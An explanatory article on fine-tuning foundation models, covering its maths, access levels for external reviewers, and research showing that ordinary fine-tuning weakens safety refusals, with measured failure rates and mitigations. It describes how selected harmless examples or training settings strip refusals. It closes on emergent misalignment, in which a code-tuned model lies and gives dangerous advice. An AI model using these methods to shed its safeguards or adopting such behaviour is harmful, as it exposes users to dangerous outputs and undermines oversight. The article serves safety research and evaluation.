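# Fine-tuning of foundation models: downstream risks and access for external reviewers

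## What fine-tuning is and who does it

Fine-tuning changes how an existing AI model behaves by training it further, on a smaller dataset or against a reward signal. People mostly apply it to foundation models, which one organisation trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a near-synonym, "general-purpose AI", for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.) The practice is common. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's paid service alone, according to the company's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). The job site Indeed, for instance, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its job recommendations, and shortened its prompts by 80%.

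A company that fine-tunes a model for its own work may weaken the model's safety behaviour, by accident or on purpose. An outside tester can use the same procedure to find out what the model could do if someone misused it, including things it never does under ordinary prompting. Because fine-tuning can both create risks and reveal them, it is hard to decide who should be able to fine-tune a given model, and whether anyone can judge its safety without doing so.

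### Four roles and one hospital

Suppose a hospital wants a model that turns a doctor's notes into a discharge summary. The organisation that trained the foundation model is the developer. The hospital is the deployer, because it puts the model into a service that its staff use. A downstream modifier is anyone other than the developer who alters the model. Here, that is the hospital if its own engineers run the training, or a software contractor if the hospital buys a finished product. An external reviewer is a person or body independent of the developer that tests or audits the model, such as a government institute that examines the foundation model before release or a university group that examines the hospital's version afterwards.

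The example is close to real practice. OpenAI's notebook *Reinforcement Fine Tuning* adapts a model to predict outcomes from doctor-patient transcripts. However, the accompanying guide, *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), includes a notice that OpenAI does not intend its services for personalised diagnosis or treatment.

European law divides the roles a little differently. In the definition that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, a "downstream provider" is anyone who provides an AI system that integrates an AI model. This includes a contractor who does not change the model's weights, so a downstream provider is not necessarily a downstream modifier.

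*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) says a model consists of components such as code and weights, while a system also includes the infrastructure and the user interface. The European Commission also counts an interface as a system component. The hospital's system might include a login, a link to patient records and a filter that blocks any summary containing another patient's name. Fine-tuning changes the model but not the filter. Someone who downloads only the weights gets none of the filters that the developer runs around its own copy.

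### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Pretraining sets those numbers. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, leading models have more than a trillion parameters and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, while later training uses far smaller datasets and covers a narrower range of subjects.

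The developer usually does the first part of this later training. *Integrating Performance Tools in Model Reasoning for GPU Kernel Optimization* (2025) describes the usual order as instruction tuning on example dialogues, which teaches the model to converse, followed by reinforcement learning for properties such as safety. In one popular form of reinforcement learning, human annotators label which outputs they prefer, and training pushes the model towards them. Trained refusals come from this stage. Developers also get a growing share of their capability gains from post-training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the international report.

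The developer's safety training is therefore a kind of fine-tuning. The hospital's training comes later and changes the same weights using the same methods. If the weights after pretraining and safety training are $\Phi_0$, the hospital ends up with $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, and all the effects of its fine-tuning, wanted or unwanted, come from $\Delta\Phi$.

### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

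In supervised fine-tuning the hospital supplies pairs: a set of notes $x$ and the summary $y$ that a good doctor wrote from them. Training adjusts the weights to make the written summary more probable, one token at a time. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write this as a quantity to maximise; with the sign reversed it is the usual loss function:

$$L(\Phi) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{Z}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

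Here $\mathcal{Z}$ is the dataset, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the summary, and $P_\Phi$ is the probability that the model gives it after the notes and the earlier tokens. A correct token that the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training corrects the model most strongly where it gave the correct token a low probability. The sum covers only the hospital's examples, so it has no term for refusing dangerous requests or for any other behaviour that the dataset leaves out.

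Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no model answers. The hospital writes a grader, a program that gives each attempted summary a score, and the training loop samples several attempts per prompt, scores them and shifts the weights towards the better ones. The aim is to maximise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\ y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts and $r$ is the grader's score. With $K$ attempts $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(K)}$ at one prompt, the policy-gradient method that *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) sets out amounts to a step that lowers

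$$L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A^{(k)} \log \pi_\theta(y^{(k)} \mid x)$$

The logarithm is the same one as in the supervised loss, summed over all the tokens of an attempt. But the model now generates the text itself, and each attempt has a fixed weight $A^{(k)}$, the advantage, which is positive for good attempts and negative for bad ones. A common method, GRPO, takes a group of attempts at the same prompt and sets each one's advantage to its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero).

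If a model makes four attempts at a summary and the grader passes only the first, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is why OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot reach higher performance by this method. When reinforcement fine-tuning fails to bring out a dangerous ability, reviewers therefore can't tell from that result alone whether the model lacks the ability or never produced a first success for the grader to reward. Supervised examples can sometimes provide that first success.

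Many recipes also subtract a penalty, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as in the objective in *DéjàQ* (2026). The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of a reference copy, so it preserves some of the old behaviour. But whoever controls the training code chooses $\beta$ and can remove the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero.

### Low-rank adaptation

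Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and the result is a second model as large as the first. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, that means another 350 gigabytes for each adapted version. Hu and colleagues, at Microsoft, found a much cheaper way, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. They freeze each original weight matrix $W$ and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

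$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the user picks. In practice, a constant scales the product $BA$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a layer's width and 8 as the rank. A square matrix of that width holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. The two thin matrices hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, which is 1/256 as many, or about 0.4%. The fraction is smaller for wider layers and lower ranks, and at GPT-3's width of 12,288 and a rank of 4 it is 1/1,536.

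Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the full GPT-3 model with adapters on only some of its matrices. This cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the graphics memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The adapter's owner can keep it as a separate file or merge it into the weights, after which the model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting $BA$ from the merged weights restores the original weights. Storing a hundred adapted versions takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. These properties suit a company that serves many customers from one base model. They also mean that a harmful modification can be a small file, which anyone who has the same base model can apply.

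Training so few numbers apparently sacrifices very little performance on the datasets that most people use. Thinking Machines varied the rank of LoRA adapters from 1 to 512 on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and compared the results with full fine-tuning. LoRA did as well on small and medium supervised datasets. It did worse when the dataset outgrew the adapter's capacity, and when the adapters covered only the attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another and which Hu and colleagues had chosen. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The company attributes this to each graded attempt carrying roughly one bit of information. By that estimate, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters.

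Models with equal scores can still differ, though. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight matrices that the two methods produce and found very different structure in their singular value decompositions, which break a matrix down into directions ranked by strength. I think this is a reason for some care in applying safety findings from one method to the other.

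### Three routes to a modified model

The hospital could download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can run and fine-tune. Its engineers could then inspect all of the model's weights, activations (the intermediate values as it processes a text) and gradients (the directions in which training would push each weight). They could change any of these, using any data and any loss function, and patient records would never leave the building. They could also keep the resulting model permanently, because no one can recall weights after release. Kembery and colleagues point out that the developer also can no longer see who is using the model or for what.

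A developer's paid service offers much less. Under OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer uploads prompts, defines a grader, starts the job, watches the scores of successive checkpoints and then uses the finished model through the company's ordinary interface. Several dozen examples can be enough to start, and the maximum is 50,000. OpenAI automatically screens the training and test files before using them. The hospital can therefore change the weights, within the settings on offer, but it works with the model only through outputs and training metrics. It keeps its data, its grader and the right to query the tuned model for as long as the company runs the base model. That period can be short. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of its o4-mini model, and the company is winding down the self-serve platform altogether. Microsoft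 (2026) has also sold reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini through its Azure cloud.

OpenAI has worked directly with some large customers to fine-tune its models. Its staff spent several weeks with SK Telecom fine-tuning GPT-4 for customer service in Korean, which by OpenAI's own figures raised the quality of conversation summaries by 35%. For Harvey, which makes legal software, they changed every step of training and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law. Such close involvement makes it harder to distinguish the developer from the downstream modifier.

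The third route is special access for external reviewers, which a developer grants case by case under an agreement that sets what the reviewer can see and change. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists options that an ordinary customer would not normally get: the model's raw reasoning, a helpful-only version (one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests), the ability to switch off input and output filters, fine-tuning on data the reviewer chooses, and a custom loss function. The reviewer can work through a programming interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the reviewer does not keep a copy of the modified model. Charnock and colleagues also suggest non-disclosure agreements and temporary accounts that expire automatically.

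### Depths of access

Reviewers and developers describe these arrangements with three terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines them roughly as follows.

- Black-box access: the reviewer can write inputs, query the system and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access: the reviewer also gets part of the inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities behind each token.
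- White-box access: the reviewer has the full system, including weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune it.

A fourth type of access, called "de facto white-box" access, lets a reviewer run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters. This appeals to developers that fear theft.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as a minimum, arguing that it works for any kind of model and that its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. But that fidelity comes from testing the whole system at once. If the hospital's assistant declines to answer a question about lethal doses, a reviewer who can only query it cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters for fine-tuning because a downstream modifier who holds the weights can run them without the filter.

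Fine-tuning fits awkwardly on this scale, I think because the three terms mostly rank how much a person can read. Fine-tuning is a form of write access, meaning permission to change a model's weights, internal states or safeguards. The hospital that pays for a fine-tuning service, for example, can change weights it will never see. Charnock and colleagues put part of fine-tuning in the grey-box category, but Casper and colleagues do not. Kembery and colleagues treat sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying as separate styles of access. They warn that a single spectrum from closed to open can suggest that what people can do with a model increases steadily, which may not be true.

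## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Supervised fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals because its loss has no term for them. A hospital could train a model on harmless discharge summaries and find afterwards that it answers requests for malware that it used to decline. This is unintended safety loss, in which a model refuses fewer harmful requests after a user trains it on harmless data for a legitimate purpose. It can occur without the broad misbehaviour that researchers call emergent misalignment.

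Researchers measure how much fine-tuning weakens refusals by sending the model the same harmful requests before and after training and counting the share it fails to refuse. Most papers call this share the attack success rate, even when the test involves no attack; failure rate is a plainer name. Some teams ask a second language model to judge each answer. Others search the answer for stock refusal phrases, such as apologies, and so count a rambling, useless reply as a failure if it contains none of them. Rates from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

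### The 2023 experiments

The best-known early measurements come from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (through the company's paid service) and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of dialogues about images. Each training run made one pass through the data.

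The test used 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
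| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The "before" figures for one model differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training, so a change of prompt can't explain the increases. Refusals of requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than refusals of other requests in every case they present, so a deployer that checks only one or two kinds of request could miss the weakening.

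### Newer models

Models released since then show the same effect, but its size varies enormously from one experiment to the next.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest losses in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained all the weights of two open-weight models on just 100 random examples from Alpaca. The failure rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 7.3% to 63.6%. A copy of the Llama model given extra safety training on 10,000 refusals beforehand still went from 0% to 59.6%.

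Narrower tasks do less damage, at least at first. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained three open-weight models on school mathematics problems and on translating questions into database queries. Five passes through the data raised the failure rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.5% to 7.6% with the mathematics and to 28.5% with the database queries. After twenty passes, the rates were 14.5% and 45.0%. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which started at 23.6%, reached 42.0% and 62.4%.

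Safety also degrades when models are fine-tuned with low-rank adapters (LoRA). *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial degradation in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on the same mathematics problems. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same effect in models that take speech and other sound as input.

Other experiments found very little loss of safety. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples, and its average harmfulness score fell from 1.18 to 1.13 on a five-point scale. Training on the whole Alpaca dataset instead raised it to 1.38. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, describe the degradation from ordinary harmless data as comparatively modest in their tests of two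 Llama models and Qwen3-4B.

Part of the variation comes from the training examples. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) showed that some harmless examples weaken refusals far more than others. As summarized in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), training on 100 selected examples raised the failure rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. A content filter will not catch such examples because their content is harmless. A well-meaning user could unknowingly have a few in an ordinary dataset.

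Almost all of these recent measurements come from open-weight models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Guo and colleagues say it is an open question whether much larger frontier models have the same fragility.

### Refusals that depend on the opening tokens

Each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure, here is" usually continues as an answer. Guan and colleagues use the term "shallow alignment" for a finding from earlier work that current safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of the reply.

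If refusals depend on how a response opens, they would be easy to lose by accident. In an ordinary training set, the answers start straight away. Training on them makes the model more likely to open with an answer, and some of that increase can carry over to harmful questions. For example, if the probability of an apologetic opening on a harmful request falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the model will start to answer six times in ten, even if nothing else has changed.

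Guo and colleagues tested how much the failures depend on the opening tokens of a reply by forcing their weakened models to begin each reply with a refusal phrase. In the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals before its 100 Alpaca examples, this cut the failure rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. In a copy trained on only 256 refusals, it cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%. The opening tokens therefore account for nearly all of the loss in the first model. The second model still gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests after the refusal phrase, so fine-tuning must have affected more than the opening tokens.

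They also measured the model's internal signals as it generated its first token. After the harmless training, the signal for refusing still rose through the layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher. Copying the final layer's state from the undamaged model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original margin between the two signals. The audio study likewise found that fine-tuning suppressed refusal while the model could still detect harmful content, and *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour within the weights rather than erasing it. If that is right, repair should need few resources, and the mitigation experiments suggest that this is often the case.

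### Task gradients that oppose safety gradients

The explanation based on opening tokens describes what changes in the output, while a second explanation addresses why training on an unrelated task would affect refusals.

Let $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$ be the loss on refusals: the average of $-\log P_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful request})$ for a model with weights $\theta$. The user does not train on this loss, but it still has a value and a gradient, $g_{\text{safe}}$. The user's own data gives a different gradient, $g_{\text{task}}$, and one training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights to

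$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{task}}$$

For a small step, the safety loss at the new weights is approximately its old value plus the gradient times the distance moved:

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + g_{\text{safe}} \cdot (\theta' - \theta)$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}}$$

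The sign of the inner product therefore determines how a step on the user's task affects refusals. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and the step also strengthens refusals. If they are at right angles, refusals stay the same to first order. If they oppose each other, the safety loss rises and refusals weaken.

If a model has only two weights, with $g_{\text{safe}} = (3, -1)$, $g_{\text{task}} = (-1, 2)$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the inner product is $3 \times (-1) + (-1) \times 2 = -5$, so one step raises the safety loss by 0.05. If the loss starts at 0.10, this step raises it to 0.15, and the probability of refusing falls from 90% to 86%. Ten such steps would bring the loss to 0.60 and the probability of refusing to 55% if the gradients stayed the same. With a task gradient of $(2, 1)$, the inner product would be $+5$, and one step would lower the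 safety loss by 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues measured these quantities in real models and found that the safety gradient is concentrated in few directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ten strongest directions hold 85% of its squared magnitude, compared with 45% for the mathematics gradient and 35% for the code gradient. During training on those tasks, the cosine between the safety and task gradients fluctuated around zero and was often negative. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also reports a negative inner product in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. Training on harmless data therefore works against refusals intermittently, and the losses can add up over a long training run.

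However, fine-tuning can weaken refusals even without conflict at the start of training. Guo and colleagues used an existing score to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, and trained the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. The model's failure rate was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. When they picked the examples with a second score, the failure rate was 66.7%. They conclude that conflict weakens refusals further, but that ordinary drift of the weights is enough to weaken them.

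That result could also mean that choosing examples before training can only avoid the conflicts that exist at that point. The derivation above holds for a single small step, and both gradients change as the weights move. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the first-order account fails because the curvature of the task loss keeps turning the task gradient, so a path that starts at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions can bend towards them. The paper derives a law under which the safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time $t$. Roughly, a steady turning force gives a displacement proportional to $t^2$, and the safety loss rises with the square of the displacement, so doubling the training time multiplies the increase in safety loss by 16.

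The failure rates that Zhang and colleagues measured do not accelerate like that. On the database task, the Llama model's failure rate rose from 1.5% to 28.5% in the first five passes and took fifteen more to reach 45.0%. This doesn't refute the law, because a failure rate cannot exceed 100% and is not the same quantity as the safety loss. But the law is not much help in predicting how many harmful requests a particular model will answer.

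### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

A third explanation is that fine-tuning data can include harmless requests that the original model wrongly refuses. Suppose that in the hospital's data, a pharmacist asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. The original model refuses because the question resembles one from someone planning harm, but the training example gives the correct clinical answer. Training on it moves the model from refusing to complying, the same change that training on a harmful example would produce.

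Wang and colleagues call this a behavioural transition and asked when it carries over to requests that are actually harmful. In their controlled experiments, it did so only when two conditions were both met. First, the model initially refused the harmless training requests often enough that training required a large change. Second, the requests did not share a superficial feature that let the model fit the examples without changing its general tendency to refuse.

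The second condition made a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused 91% of the requests in one harmless dataset and 94% in another. It failed to refuse 69% of the harmful test requests after training on the first dataset, and 5% after training on the second. Wang and colleagues ran each condition only once and built the data to produce the effect, so these figures are weak evidence of how often it occurs in practice. Their finding that ordinary instruction data had a modest effect fits the theory, since models seldom refuse such requests.

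Organisations in medicine, security and law enforcement probably have the most reason to worry, because their legitimate questions often sound dangerous. They are also the most likely to fine-tune a model because it refuses too much. They want it to refuse less in their own subject, but it is difficult to keep the change from spreading to other subjects.

These explanations are compatible. A dataset full of wrongly refused questions would produce task gradients that oppose the safety gradient, and the effect would appear first in the opening tokens. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including "elasticity", in which a fine-tuned model reverts towards what it learned in pretraining, where it saw far more data than in safety training.

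### Are poor training settings to blame?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't necessarily damage refusals. They attribute much of the loss to badly chosen learning rates and batch sizes. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the batch size is the number of examples the training program averages over before taking a step. Large steps from small batches are noisy and can move the weights out of what earlier researchers call a "safety basin", a region in which refusals survive.

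Kim and colleagues' main evidence is a search over training settings for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on Dolly with default settings gave a failure rate of 16.0%, measured by keyword matching. The best settings lowered it to 4.6% and raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following on a scale from 1 to 10, from 4.46 to 4.89. For Alpaca, the failure rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67. Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the weights, without any training data. As the noise increased, refusals disappeared while the model's usefulness declined only slowly.

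Qi and colleagues saw part of this in 2023, when a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally produced more harmful answers. This view also helps to explain why training on 100 random examples ruined refusals for Guo and colleagues. They trained all the weights for five passes at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 20. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples it fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues describe the early loss of general ability as mild, but a company that saw a 14-point drop would probably discard the model and start again. Their most dramatic figures are therefore stronger evidence that refusals are fragile than that a competent user will lose them.

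Training settings cannot be the whole explanation, however. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca using the officially recommended settings, with batches of 128, and the harmfulness rate still rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, with batches of 64, and got a 28.5% failure rate after fine-tuning on database queries.

The choice of data also matters. When Kim and colleagues trained on samples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, the failure rate was 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000, and the models were at least about as useful as those trained on Dolly or Alpaca. Good settings helped much less against disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful prompts written to get around refusals, the Llama model failed 48.9% of the time with good settings and 57.5% with default settings.

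The optimistic view also faces a theoretical objection. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive limits on how much a user can improve a model's capability without reducing its safety, even with training methods that take safety into account. The limits depend on how similar the user's data is to the safety data and on how much their contexts overlap. This result is compatible with both views, because some tasks would allow improvement with almost no loss of safety and others would not. On the present evidence, poor settings probably explain more than half of the safety loss in the Llama 2 experiments, but a careful user should still expect some loss from many ordinary datasets.

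### What a well-meaning user can do

The simplest precaution is to mix safety examples, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, into the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 safety examples reduced the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, adding 500 reduced it to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 reduced it to 22.1%. More examples did not keep helping, and the rate stayed far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. They left the effect on task performance for later work.

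Later experiments measured both. The table compares plain fine-tuning with several precautions; the last column gives the score that each team used for usefulness.

| Precaution | Model and data | Failure rate, plain → with precaution | Usefulness, plain → with precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better settings (Kim and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 16.0% → 4.6% | MT-Bench 4.46 → 4.89 |
| Safety examples (Kim and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 16.0% → 4.8% | MT-Bench 4.46 → 4.30 |
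| Safety examples (Kim and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 18.5% → 9.8% | MT-Bench 4.98 → 4.97 |
| Weight averaging (Kim and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 16.0% → 2.7% | MT-Bench 4.46 → 4.33 |
| LoRA (Guo and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 71.2% → 44.8% | MMLU 28.0% → 65.3% |
| Gradient projection (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, database queries | 28.5% → 0.0% | Task score 0.983 → 0.980 |

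Safety examples have little downside in these tests, but users have to decide how much weight to give them. Zhang and colleagues found that the best balance between the safety and task losses depends on the task. A wide range of weights worked for code but only a narrow range worked for mathematics, so a weight that suits one project can fail on the next. The protection also weakens with more training. With safety examples mixed into the database task, the Llama model's failure rate was 20.0% after five passes and 38.5% after twenty, compared with 28.5% and 45.0% for plain training. A variant that addresses the weakness of the opening tokens by training the model to refuse several tokens into a reply had lower failure rates, at 10.8% and 25.0%.

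Users can also limit how far the weights move, which LoRA does as a side effect of training few parameters. After 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues' Llama model had a failure rate of 2.4% with LoRA and 75.4% with full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure was 44.8%, although Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached only 9.1% under the same conditions. Users who see LoRA preserve refusals in a small pilot should test again after the full run.

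Weight averaging is the method that Kim and colleagues propose. The training program keeps a running average of the weights that starts from the original model,

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ are the newest weights and $\beta$ controls how much of the old average remains. It needs no safety data. But too much averaging prevents the model from learning the task: on Dolly, raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.4 brought the failure rate down from 2.7% to zero and the MT-Bench score down from 4.33 to 3.29.

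Gradient projection follows directly from the first-order formula. At each step the program computes both gradients, and if their inner product is negative it removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety. In the simple version that *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out, this gives

$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\; g_{\text{safe}}$$

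With the vectors from before, $g'_{\text{task}} = (-1, 2) + 0.5 \times (3, -1) = (0.5, 1.5)$, whose inner product with $g_{\text{safe}}$ is zero. The correction slows progress on the task. The original step would have lowered the task loss by about $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$, and the corrected one lowers it by 0.025.

The example loses half the progress because its two gradients conflict strongly. The share lost equals the square of the cosine between them, so at a cosine of −0.1 it would be 1%. Zhang and colleagues observed cosines around zero, so it makes sense that their version, which removes about ten safety directions and needs only one safety example, lowered the Llama model's scores on the database and mathematics tasks by 0.3 points or less.

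The main drawback of projection is that it requires control of the training code, which customers of a paid service usually lack. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the only setting they could change was the number of passes through the data. Customers can still choose the training data and add safety examples, but they have to rely on the provider for the rest. *DataShield* (2026) scored harmless examples by how much they were likely to weaken refusals. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were safer than they had been before fine-tuning. Such a filter also discards material that the user may have wanted.

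Repairing a model after fine-tuning may be the least demanding option. Guo and colleagues took models whose refusals had weakened after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples and trained them on 10 safety examples, which brought the failure rate down to 0%. For models fine-tuned on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Scores on MMLU and two other question-answering tests mostly stayed level or improved slightly, although one model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

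None of those tests measures whether the repaired model also refuses harmless requests, a side effect that other precautions have. When Kim and colleagues tuned the settings for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, its failure rate on plain harmful requests fell from 63.5% to 13.3%, but its score on complex harmless prompts also fell, from 88.6 to 80.0. A model that declines a legitimate question about a drug overdose is also a safety problem for the hospital, so the hospital would need to test the fine-tuned model on both harmful and harmless requests before using it.

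## Harms that appear outside the fine-tuning task

Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests, but it can also lead to harm that nobody requested. A model fine-tuned to write flawed code may suggest violence to a user who wants to make money quickly, and a model fine-tuned to expand plot summaries may reproduce long passages of a novel that was not in its fine-tuning set. The fine-tuning data does not plainly contain the harmful output in either case.

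Fine-tuning adds a harm if the training data supply an ability or tendency that the original model lacked, and amplifies a harm if training makes an existing ability or tendency show more often. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the training data to see whether the harm persists, or by bringing out the same behaviour in the original model without any training. This matters in practice because an amplified harm originates in the foundation model, so anyone who fine-tunes that model may bring it out.

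### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The users in the data never asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

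The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would wish for. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. The first paired the same requests with secure code. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned, which rules out the coding requests and the fine-tuning process as the cause. The second kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Those models also passed the standard test, so the insecure code alone could not explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns from what an answer implies about its author, since someone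 who secretly plants a vulnerability is probably malicious, while someone who supplies a requested example need not be.

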